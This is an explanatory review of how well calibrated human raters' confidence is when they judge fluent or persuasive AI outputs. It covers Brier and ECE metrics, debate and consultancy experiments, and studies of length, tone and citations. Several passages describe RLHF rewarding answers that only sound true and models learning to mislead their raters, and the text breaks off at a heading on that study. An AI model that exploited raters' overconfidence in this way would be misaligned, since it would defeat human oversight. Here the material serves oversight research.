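# Calibration of human raters' confidence when judging persuasive AI outputs

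## What calibrated confidence is and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with general-knowledge quizzes. It now matters to AI developers too, because people judge very large numbers of AI outputs and often say how certain they are of each judgement. Suppose a rater reads a chatbot's well-written, unhedged answer to a factual question, marks it correct and enters "90% sure". About one in ten of the answers they mark this way will be wrong if they are well calibrated, but perhaps three in ten if they are overconfident. A developer who sees only the 90% cannot tell which is the case.

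Several kinds of work depend on such numbers. Companies train language models on raters' judgements. Evaluators use raters to find out how often a finished model is right, and may accept every judgement above some level of confidence and send the rest to a second reader. If raters who report 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, three times as many errors get through as the evaluator planned for. Researchers on oversight ask whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and for this the stated confidence matters almost as much as the verdict. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hope that a judge who cannot follow an argument will at least report doubt, so that nobody ends up sure of a falsehood when the method fails.

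There is some direct evidence that raters' confidence numbers matter for training. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where crowd workers label medical and scientific data. When the condition was rare, pooling the workers' probabilities gave better labels than pooling their yes-or-no answers. Correcting the pooled probabilities for systematic error substantially lowered both the error rate and the calibration error. However, nobody was trying to persuade these workers, and persuasion makes AI text harder to judge.

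### RLHF, consultancy, debate and the QuALITY stories

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. People score or rank the model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgements. Michael and colleagues point out that if raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one that sounds true, the training rewards sounding true. Recording raters' confidence can partly reduce this problem, because developers can give less weight to a comparison made at 55% confidence than to one made at 95%. This helps only if raters are right more often when they say 95%.

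Consultancy is an experimental protocol in which one advisor, the consultant, argues to a judge for one of two answers. A coin flip decides which answer the consultant must defend, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. The judge knows this can happen but not when, and may ask questions before choosing an answer. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because in both, a person who lacks the facts deals with one expert they cannot trust. However, a deployed model may be right far more than half the time, so a level of trust that would be reckless in consultancy could be reasonable with an ordinary chatbot.

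In debate, two advisors with equal access to the facts argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would put a debater who makes a false claim at a disadvantage. In most of their sessions, Michael and colleagues used human advisors, many from a university debating team, and in the rest they used GPT-4. Their judges decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models for all debaters and consultants, fixed the number of rounds at three and limited every transcript to 900 words. The judge questioned the advisors in some sessions and only read a finished transcript in others.

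Both teams took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The advisors read the whole story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the short quotations they choose to reveal, which software checks against the original. The stories are science fiction, so judges cannot rely on what they already know. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges started out with a probability between 45% and 55%. The experimenters have an answer key, so they can check every stated confidence against the correct answer, which is seldom possible with the questions people ask chatbots. The advisors' only advantage is having read the story, so the set-up does not reproduce an advisor who reasons better than the judge.

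The answer key comes from annotators who answered with no time limit. *QuALITY* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes a check in which these annotators earned a bonus for agreeing with the majority and flagged questions that were ambiguous or had no answer. The dataset excludes questions that most of them flagged.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of judgements that are right. Calibration compares that share with the confidence the rater stated. A calibrated rater is right on 80% of the judgements they make with 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well the rater's confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low that confidence is overall.

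A rater can do well on any one of accuracy, calibration and discrimination (giving higher confidence to right verdicts than to wrong ones) and badly on the other two. Suppose one rater is right 55% of the time and enters 55% confidence on every item. This rater is perfectly calibrated but barely more accurate than a coin flip, and because their confidence never varies, it can't be used to tell which verdicts are more likely to be right. A second rater is right 95% of the time but enters 60% on every item. Their accuracy is excellent, but their confidence is 35 points too low and also doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. A third rater is right only half the time, and enters 95% whenever they are right and 85% whenever they are wrong. They are overconfident by 40 points on average, but their confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones perfectly.

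A developer should want the third rater. A modest number of gold items, whose right answers the developer already knows, would soon show that the answers this rater gives at 85% confidence are wrong. A developer can often repair calibration afterwards by reinterpreting the rater's confidence scores, but this cannot create discrimination that the rater lacks.

People's calibration can also improve without a matching gain in discrimination. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in photographs were of a type that can indicate cancer. They first judged with feedback on the right answers, then watched an AI's predictions, and later judged without any help. Those who had watched an AI that gave cautious probabilities cut their calibration error by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041 on the "reliability" measure defined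 in the next paragraphs. They had become less certain in general but no better at telling which cells deserved doubt, as their discrimination rose no more than that of the groups who had seen other displays.

### The formulas, and one worked example

Take N judgements. Each has a stated confidence p and an outcome o, which is 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong. Sort the judgements into bins by confidence. For bin k, let nₖ be the number of judgements, cₖ their mean confidence and aₖ the share that were right; let a be the share right overall. The simplest summary is overconfidence, the mean of all the p minus a. Expected calibration error (ECE) looks inside the bins:

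ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |cₖ − aₖ|

This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with large bins counting for more. The vertical bars drop the sign, so ECE cannot distinguish a timid rater from a brash one. The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. A rater who says 90% loses 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and the penalties are such that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score (the property that makes it a proper scoring rule). Murphy showed in 1973, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts, that the score divides into three parts:

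Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (cₖ − aₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (aₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

Despite its name, reliability measures error, so zero is the best value. It uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them, so large gaps count for more. Resolution measures discrimination. It grows as the share of correct judgements in each bin moves away from the overall share, and it is zero for a rater who enters the same number every time. Uncertainty depends only on how often the rater was right, and equals the Brier score of someone who enters that overall share on every item. The sum is exact when all the judgements in a bin carry the same stated confidence, and approximate when a bin covers a range.

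Selective accuracy and coverage describe what happens when a developer keeps only the confident judgements. For a threshold t:

selective accuracy = right judgements with p ≥ t, divided by all judgements with p ≥ t

coverage = judgements with p ≥ t, divided by N

Now suppose a rater makes 100 judgements and uses three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Judgements | Right | Share right | Gap | Selective accuracy at this threshold | Coverage |
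|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 | 66% | 100% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 72% | 50% |
| 95% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 20 points | 75% | 20% |

Accuracy is 66% and mean confidence is 73%, so the rater is overconfident by 7 percentage points. ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.07. The Brier score is 0.2315, which equals reliability (0.011) minus resolution (0.0039) plus uncertainty (0.2244).

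The ECE of 0.07 understates the problem for a developer, because all of it comes from the upper half of the scale, where they would act on the number. Someone who kept only the 95% judgements would expect one error in the batch of 20 and would get five. The result is worse still when the Brier score is decomposed. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* gives a simple test of whether probabilities are useful, which is that resolution should exceed reliability. The rater's probabilities fail this test. Entering 66% on every item would have scored 0.2244, better than the 0.2315 the rater earned by trying to tell the items apart. Rereading their three levels as 60%, 70% and 75% removes the reliability term and brings the score to 0.2205. That is only slightly better than 0.2244, because there was little discrimination to recover.

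Another common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly picked right judgement has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative, and 1 means that every right judgement has higher confidence than every wrong one. This rater gets 0.57. Like the curve of selective accuracy against coverage, this measure depends only on the order of the confidence values. Squeezing every value towards 50% would change ECE substantially but wouldn't affect either of these measures.

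The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a fall in the score does not by itself show better calibration. Khan and colleagues took lower Brier scores in debate than in consultancy as a sign of better calibration, but judges were also right more often in debate, which alone would lower the score. The components of the score also depend on which event is being predicted. In the example above, the event was that the rater was right. It could instead be that answer A is correct. If A is correct half the time and the rater does equally well either way, the Brier score stays at 0.2315 and reliability at 0.011, but uncertainty becomes 0.25 and resolution 0.0295, more than seven times as large, because resolution now also rewards picking the right answer. The blood cell experiment used this second version, so its resolution figures are not comparable with those from the first.

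### How the figures can mislead

Small samples are the main difficulty in measuring calibration. In the worked example, a rater who was perfectly calibrated at 95% confidence would get 15 or fewer right out of 20 only about once in 400 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap in the bottom row. Luck could plausibly explain the gap in the middle row, because a rater who was perfectly calibrated at 80% would get 21 or fewer right out of 30 about one time in eight.

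ECE makes this worse because it adds up the gaps without their signs, so chance errors in different bins can't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated rater who made the same 100 judgements at the same confidence levels would have an ECE of about 0.05 on average. The rater's 0.07 is therefore much weaker evidence of miscalibration than it would be if the expected value were zero. With a thousand judgements, the ECE expected from chance alone drops below 0.02. When two groups of raters are equally well calibrated, the group with fewer judgements will therefore tend to look worse.

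The estimated ECE depends on the number of bins. If there are too few, opposite errors can cancel within a bin. For example, a rater who is right 70% of the time at 60% confidence and 80% of the time at 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.10 when the two levels are binned separately, but an ECE of zero when they share a bin and have equal numbers of judgements. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) observed such underestimates in practice with the 15 equal bins customary for machine classifiers. If there are too many bins, each holds too few judgements to give a stable average. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the number of bins giving the least biased estimate rises with sample size. The number should rise slowly, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) mentions a rule under which it grows with the cube root of the sample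 size, so that doubling the bins takes eight times the data.

Studies of human raters rarely have that much data. *Russian Norms for 500 General-Knowledge Questions* cites a recommendation of 200 data points for each level of confidence. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, estimating one person's miscalibration before giving them feedback often takes 100 trials or more. Michael and colleagues had between 76 and 154 sessions in each of their four conditions, and used bins ten percentage points wide. To fill the bins, they drew their calibration curves from the probabilities that judges gave at every turn, not only the last. This was sensible given how little data they had, but successive probabilities from one judge in one session are not independent, so the curves rest on less evidence than the number of points suggests.

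Errors in the answer key also make judges look overconfident. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters afterwards whether the official answer was right, and estimated from the replies that even an ideal judge would score about 92.5%. A judge who understood every story perfectly and was always 100% sure would then look overconfident by 7.5 points. Errors in the key don't fully excuse that gap, because the judges knew that their task was to guess the official answer, and a careful judge could have allowed for bad questions. But a gap of a few points at the very top of the confidence scale is weak evidence of bad judgement.

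The best-known pattern in this research is the hard-easy effect: people tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. On two-option questions, overconfidence gives way to underconfidence at around 75% correct, according to the review *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000). The effect appears in professional work as well as in quizzes. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* found it among nurses in a clinical simulation, whose confidence also separated right judgements from wrong ones less well on the hard tasks. The obvious explanation is that people don't notice how difficult a question is.

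A good part of the effect is arithmetic. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy sits on both sides of the comparison when a researcher plots overconfidence against it. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out the consequence. With d for the proportion correct on a test and f for mean confidence, the covariance between accuracy and overconfidence is

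cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

and this is negative whenever accuracy varies more from test to test than confidence does. It nearly always does. Imagine a rater who is perfectly calibrated on every single item and takes several tests of 20 questions. By luck they score 80% on one and 60% on another, while their mean confidence stays near 70%. They seem underconfident on the first test and overconfident on the second. Merkle's conclusion is that perfect and careless raters alike show the hard-easy effect, so its presence reveals nothing about how people form their confidence.

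The ends of the scale add to this effect. On a scale from 50% to 100%, reporting errors can only raise stated confidence at the bottom and lower it at the top. Juslin and colleagues corrected some of their own data for both problems. Before the correction, overconfidence was about 6 points lower on a set of questions where people scored 10 points higher. Afterwards the difference was 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, describe another cause, unrelated to luck in the scores. The experimenter knows which items are hard, but the participant does not. On an item that carries no information, accuracy is 50% by definition, yet random noise still tips the participant towards one answer and leaves them slightly more than 50% confident. In their simulation, an ideal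 decision-maker looked overconfident on hard items and underconfident on easy ones, but perfectly calibrated when all the items were pooled.

In studies of AI outputs, any method that makes raters more accurate will also tend to make them look less overconfident, even if they are no better at knowing when they are wrong. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing groups with similar accuracy and by reporting discrimination alongside ECE.

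How researchers choose questions affects how overconfident people appear, apart from how hard the questions are. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from questions that researchers had picked by hand or by an undescribed method with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so nearly all the overconfidence was on the selected questions. Difficulty explains only part of this difference. Among sets with 65% correct, people were overconfident by 10 points on selected questions and by 5 on random ones. The likely reason is that selected questions are often trick questions, in which cues that work well in ordinary life point to the wrong answer. People stay confident because those cues are usually reliable.

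The QuALITY experiments use questions chosen for this property. One group of annotators had only a short time to skim each text, and a question counts as hard if most of them got it wrong. *SCROLLS* (2022), a collection of long-text tests that includes QuALITY, reports that half the questions are hard. Both debate teams drew on that half, and offered the judge the correct answer beside the wrong one that annotators had found most tempting. Overconfidence in those experiments may therefore reflect the questions as much as the judges. However, an answer that misled a hurried reader of the story may not mislead someone who has only heard arguments about it, and the judges did start near 50%. There is also a reason to choose questions this way. A model that trains on human approval will drift towards whatever outputs raters approve of, including wrong ones that look right, so a random sample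 of questions could make raters seem more reliable than they will be in use.

The response scale can spoil the comparison between confidence and accuracy. When there are two possible answers, or two possible verdicts on one answer, a rater who knows nothing is right half the time, and an honest probability for the option they chose cannot fall below 50%. Researchers usually allow for this in one of two ways, both described by Merkle. The rater either chooses an answer and gives a probability from 50% to 100%, or gives a probability from 0% to 100% that one named answer is right, so that 20% for A amounts to 80% for B. Both debate studies used a version of the second method. Khan and colleagues limited judges to probabilities from 5% to 95%, so judges who were always right when they answered at either limit would look underconfident by 5 points.

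Many rating forms ask the vaguer question "How confident are you, from 0 to 100?" A rater can reasonably take 0 to mean a pure guess. Suppose that rater enters 40 and is right 70% of the time. An analyst who treats the 40 as a probability will report underconfidence of 30 points. If the rater meant 40% of the way from guessing to certainty, the matching probability is 50 + 40/2, or 70%, and the calibration is exact. The analyst cannot tell from the answers alone which reading is correct, and different raters may have used different ones. ECE and the Brier score are meaningless on such a scale until someone defines what the numbers stand for. Measures that depend only on the order of the ratings are still usable within one rater's answers, but pooling raters who read the scale differently makes these measures less reliable too.

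## Why fluent and persuasive text raises confidence more than accuracy

Raters can rarely check a whole output. A chatbot's answer to a history question might contain twenty factual statements, and a rater with five minutes can look up two or three. They judge the rest by cues, which are features they can see at once and that usually accompany accuracy. The main cues are how easily the text reads, how long and detailed it is, whether it gives citations, how sure it sounds, whether its parts agree with each other, and whether it fits what the rater already believes. Reliable cues give a rater well-founded confidence without any checking. However, a text can have all of these cues and still be wrong, and language models produce such text easily.

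### When each cue tracks truth

People have good reasons to trust these cues in one another. Someone who understands a subject usually explains it more clearly than someone who doesn't, so a text that is easy to read is some evidence that its writer knows the subject. Detail is also evidence, because someone who makes things up has to invent every detail and risks being caught by a reader who knows better. People also lose credibility with colleagues when they sound certain and turn out to be wrong, so they have a reason to sound certain only when they are.

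These constraints hardly apply to a language model. It writes as smoothly when its facts are wrong as when they are right, and a one-line instruction is enough to make it sound sure in either case. Making the text longer takes almost no effort, and each added statement is another chance for error.

Citations are a good cue to accuracy when the sources exist, support the claim and are sometimes checked by readers, but not when readers only count them. A contradiction is excellent evidence of an error, because two contradictory statements can't both be true. But a false account can be perfectly consistent, and a model that picks each word to fit the words before it will often produce one. Agreement with prior beliefs may be the best cue an expert has, but it misleads raters whose beliefs about a topic are mostly wrong, because they will approve popular misconceptions and mark corrections as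 errors.

Raters also let one cue affect how they judge everything else. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark particular kinds of error in model outputs, including some that the same model had written for a different prompt. The workers marked more factual errors in these off-topic outputs, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They probably formed a bad first impression and then marked errors to match it.

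In a similar but much smaller study, *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three researchers scored answers from four chatbots on a long list of criteria. They often confused correctness with depth, and their scores reflected a few overall impressions more than the separate criteria.

### An illustrative model of persuasion

A simple model shows what happens to accuracy and confidence when a rater does not allow for persuasion. It is only an illustration, with round numbers that don't come from any experiment. Suppose that everything a rater notices about an output adds up to a single number x, which is higher the more the output seems right. For right outputs x follows a normal distribution with mean +d/2 and standard deviation 1, and for wrong outputs the mean is −d/2. The distance d measures how well the evidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. Half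 the outputs are right, and the rater knows this, so they accept an output when x is above zero. The correct probability for them to state is

P(output is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−dx))

Their confidence in the verdict is this probability if they accept the output, and one minus it if they reject it.

Now let persuasion add b to x for right and wrong outputs alike, while the rater carries on as if b were zero. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that they accept, becomes

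false positive rate = Φ(b − d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. They accept right outputs at the rate Φ(b + d/2). With d = 1, the results are:

| Persuasion (b) | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 67.1% | 70.5% | 3.4 points |
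| 1 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 74.2% | 12.1 points |

Accuracy falls slowly because the rater also accepts more of the correct outputs. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see it fall from 69% to 62%, and might not notice that the rater was accepting more than twice as many wrong outputs.

The rater is overconfident only when accepting outputs. At b = 1, they accept 81% of outputs with a mean confidence of 77%, but are right about only 57% of them. They are underconfident when rejecting outputs, averaging 64% confidence but being right 82% of the time. In this model, a rejection of a persuasive output therefore deserves more weight than the rater gives it.

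If all outputs are equally persuasive, persuasion does not affect how well the rater's probabilities separate right outputs from wrong ones. Adding the same b to every output's log-odds leaves the outputs in the same order, so the area under the ROC curve stays at 0.76. A developer with enough gold items could therefore correct the shift. At b = 1, an output that should get a probability of 50% gets 73%, so a developer who accepts only outputs rated above 73% gets back to 69% accuracy.

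This correction is not enough if some outputs are more persuasive than others. If b varies between outputs independently of whether they are correct, with a standard deviation of 1, the area under the curve falls to 0.69, and reinterpreting the rater's numbers can't restore it. If wrong outputs are more persuasive than right ones by as much as d, the rater can't tell them apart at all. Training on human approval could produce such a difference.

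Two opposing arguments can cancel b. An argument for answer A pushes x up and an argument for answer B pushes it down, so if both are equally persuasive, the evidence is ±d/2 + b − b and the first row of the table applies. If one side is more persuasive by 0.5, the second row applies when that side argues for A, and its mirror image applies when it argues for B. The rater doesn't have to know how persuasive either advisor is for the cancellation to work. This is a large part of the case for debate, and a later section covers whether judges' confidence behaves this way in practice.

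### How persuasive current models are

Experimental evidence suggests that b can be large. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

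The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. In the first experiment, they wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). Because the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of claims.

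Listeners could barely pick out the false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate claims were. Detail still persuaded these listeners, even though it no longer helped them tell whether a claim was true.

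Policy opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so these experiments measure persuasion, not calibration. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, which developers don't normally do when collecting outputs for raters. The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But raters enter their verdicts straight after reading, so this fading would do little to improve their ratings.

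### Length and explanations

The most direct test of how text affects confidence varied the wording of an answer while keeping the answer the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions, 40 per person, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. In the main experiment, with 179 people, each answer came with one of nine explanations, which expressed low, medium or high certainty and were either long, short or a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34.

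People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare sentences, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare sentences, where 0.5 is chance, and the analysis favoured no real difference. The model above predicts a similar result when persuasion is the same for all outputs, but these raters were much less able to discriminate to begin with than the model assumes. Most of them knew little about the subjects. On the exam questions, they gave their own answers after seeing the AI's, and the two matched 82% of the time.

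A separate group of 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations and were clearly overconfident on the exam questions. Part of that overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the two models were right on only 55% and 50% of the final sets. The effect of length doesn't have this problem, because each question appeared about equally often with every kind of explanation.

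Explanations had a similar effect when people predicted what a model would do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Practice may account for some of the rise in confidence, since the explanations always came second.

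AI answers can make people both more accurate and more overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered questions, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Confidence rose more, so overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when people saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw its confidence. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer alone. The changes were concentrated among people who had been unsure of their first answer, while accuracy and overconfidence barely changed among those who had started out confident.

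### Tone and rhetorical form

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving several models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers then marked factual errors in the outputs, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers carefully marked a subset of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rate.

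| Style of output | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers marked 2.2% of assertive outputs as wrong, while the researchers marked 24.6%, about eleven times the rate. For cautious outputs, the researchers' rate was less than twice the crowdworkers'. The researchers judged only about 50 or 60 outputs per style, so it isn't certain that assertive outputs contained more errors, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance. The crowdworkers did not state their confidence, so the experiment shows that they missed errors but not how sure they felt.

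Tone may matter less when there is a lot of content. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems used fewer emphatic words than human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the AI systems' persuasive advantage. A rater who had learned to discount a boastful tone would still be vulnerable to a calm answer containing many claims.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, compared eight rhetorical forms of advice. Their 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true, rated their confidence as unsure, somewhat sure or very sure, and could then ask for advice and revise their answer. The researchers wrote the advice in the role of an AI assistant. Some of it stated the key fact directly or gave step-by-step reasoning. Other advice consisted of questions, included distractions, left out the key detail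 or was meant to mislead.

Confidence rose after all eight kinds of advice, including the three that brought no reliable gain in accuracy. Socratic questions, one of those three, left accuracy about the same. For the claim that Phil Knight founded ASICS, for example, people were asked "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" The experiment had no condition in which people looked at a claim twice without advice, so a second look alone may have raised their confidence. Each kind of advice also had its own five claims, which makes comparisons between the kinds unreliable.

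Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. The advice they liked best surrounded the relevant fact with distracting details, and its effect on their accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Training an assistant on these participants' preferences would have favored that advice.

### Citations

Many AI systems now search the web and cite what they find. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who typed in their own questions and compared answers from two anonymous search-enabled models. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. They then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations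 that supported the claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones.

The votes record users' preferences, not their beliefs about accuracy, and nobody varied the citations experimentally, so this evidence doesn't establish that users didn't care whether citations were relevant. A model that searches more widely may cite more pages of every kind and also write better answers. However, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), which also analyzed users' votes, found a similar pattern. When both answers cited at least one news source, users showed no significant preference for higher-quality outlets, while the length of the answer still mattered.

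*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) varied the citations in an experiment and found that people were partly sensitive to their quality. People trusted answers with randomly chosen citations less than answers with valid ones. They also trusted an answer with one citation more than an answer with none, but five citations did not increase trust further.

Specialists seem harder to impress with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two AI answers to scientific questions. With length and content held constant, an answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win for each standard deviation by which its citations outnumbered its rival's. Drawing on a wider range of sources made it slightly more likely to win. In a second, much smaller set of comparisons by PhD-level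 annotators, answers were also chosen less often when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. Both groups could open the cited sources, and their knowledge of the literature probably helped them see when a citation was padding.

Expertise doesn't fully protect raters from this effect. The three evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues worked in communication technology and knew the experiment's purpose, but they tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were good. One prompt asked about changes in a UNESCO charter that does not exist. Gemini's answer correctly stated that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators reported a problem. Because the study had so few evaluators and no numerical measure of confidence, it is more useful as a set of examples than as an estimate of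 how often this happens.

### Source labels and prior beliefs

A cue can also come from outside the text. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people the same online comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy. Each group saw a label naming the author as a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help, or saw no label. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI assistance. On a five-point scale of logical soundness, fallacious comments got about 3.4 when the label named a human or a human with AI help, and between 2.4 and 2.6 in the other groups. Ratings of the sound comments hardly depended on the label.

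The simple model does not fit this result well. In that model, persuasion raises ratings of right and wrong outputs equally, but these labels raised ratings of only the bad arguments, bringing them closer to the good ones. This reduced d, the separation between good and bad arguments, and recalibrating the raters afterwards would not restore it.

People were almost as confident about fallacious comments as about sound ones, averaging 3.86 and 3.90 out of 5, and average confidence was about the same in every group. People who saw no label were slightly less confident about the fallacious comments, but this difference disappeared in the groups with labels. The labels had much less effect on the three language models tested on the same comments, but the models' confidence was even higher than people's.

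Prior beliefs can make people more confident when a model is wrong than when it is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions after seeing a model's answer, which was sometimes wrong. When the answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with 78% of the wrong ones and 67% of the right ones. They were also more confident after seeing a wrong answer (4.92 against 4.55 on the study's rating scale) and took less time. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so a wrong answer usually matched what people already thought. They warn that the result probably reflects this choice of questions and would not hold in general. The result still illustrates what happens when a model repeats a common misconception to a rater who shares it.

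### When fluent and persuasive text helps

AI text gives readers weak but useful cues to its accuracy. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations separated right answers from wrong ones a little better than chance, with an area under the curve of about 0.6. Their own knowledge may have helped, or the models may have worded wrong answers slightly differently. The models' internal probabilities separated the answers much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained information about errors that was mostly missing from the text.

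Fluent explanations don't always raise confidence more than other aids do. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared people who checked claims using a model's explanation with people who used retrieved passages. The explanation group was less confident, both when right and when wrong. Neither group was well calibrated, since average confidence in wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

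Some forms of persuasive text make raters more accurate because they contain facts the raters can use. In the experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Even advice containing deliberate absurdities raised it by about 18 points, probably because the key fact was still there and the absurdities were easy to spot. In the model, such advice increases both d and b. Whether the rater becomes better calibrated depends on which increases more, and the researchers did not measure calibration in a way that could settle this.

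The most promising result is that people judged a model's answers better when the tone of its explanations matched its internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues selected from their data the cases in which the wording happened to express doubt when the probability was low and certainty when it was high. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the ordinary explanations. Their own answers were no more accurate, so the gain was in knowing when to doubt the model. To get this benefit in practice, a developer would have to make the model express doubt whenever its internal probability is low. Training on raters' approval may work against this, because Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave their lowest quality scores to the cautious outputs.

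## What RLHF annotation studies show

A model that learns from raters' approval could become harder to judge without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people judge outputs from before and after RLHF. Their study is one of very few to record raters' confidence in RLHF outputs with known correct answers. Critics have since found serious faults in how the researchers trained their models, though not in how they collected the ratings.

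### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

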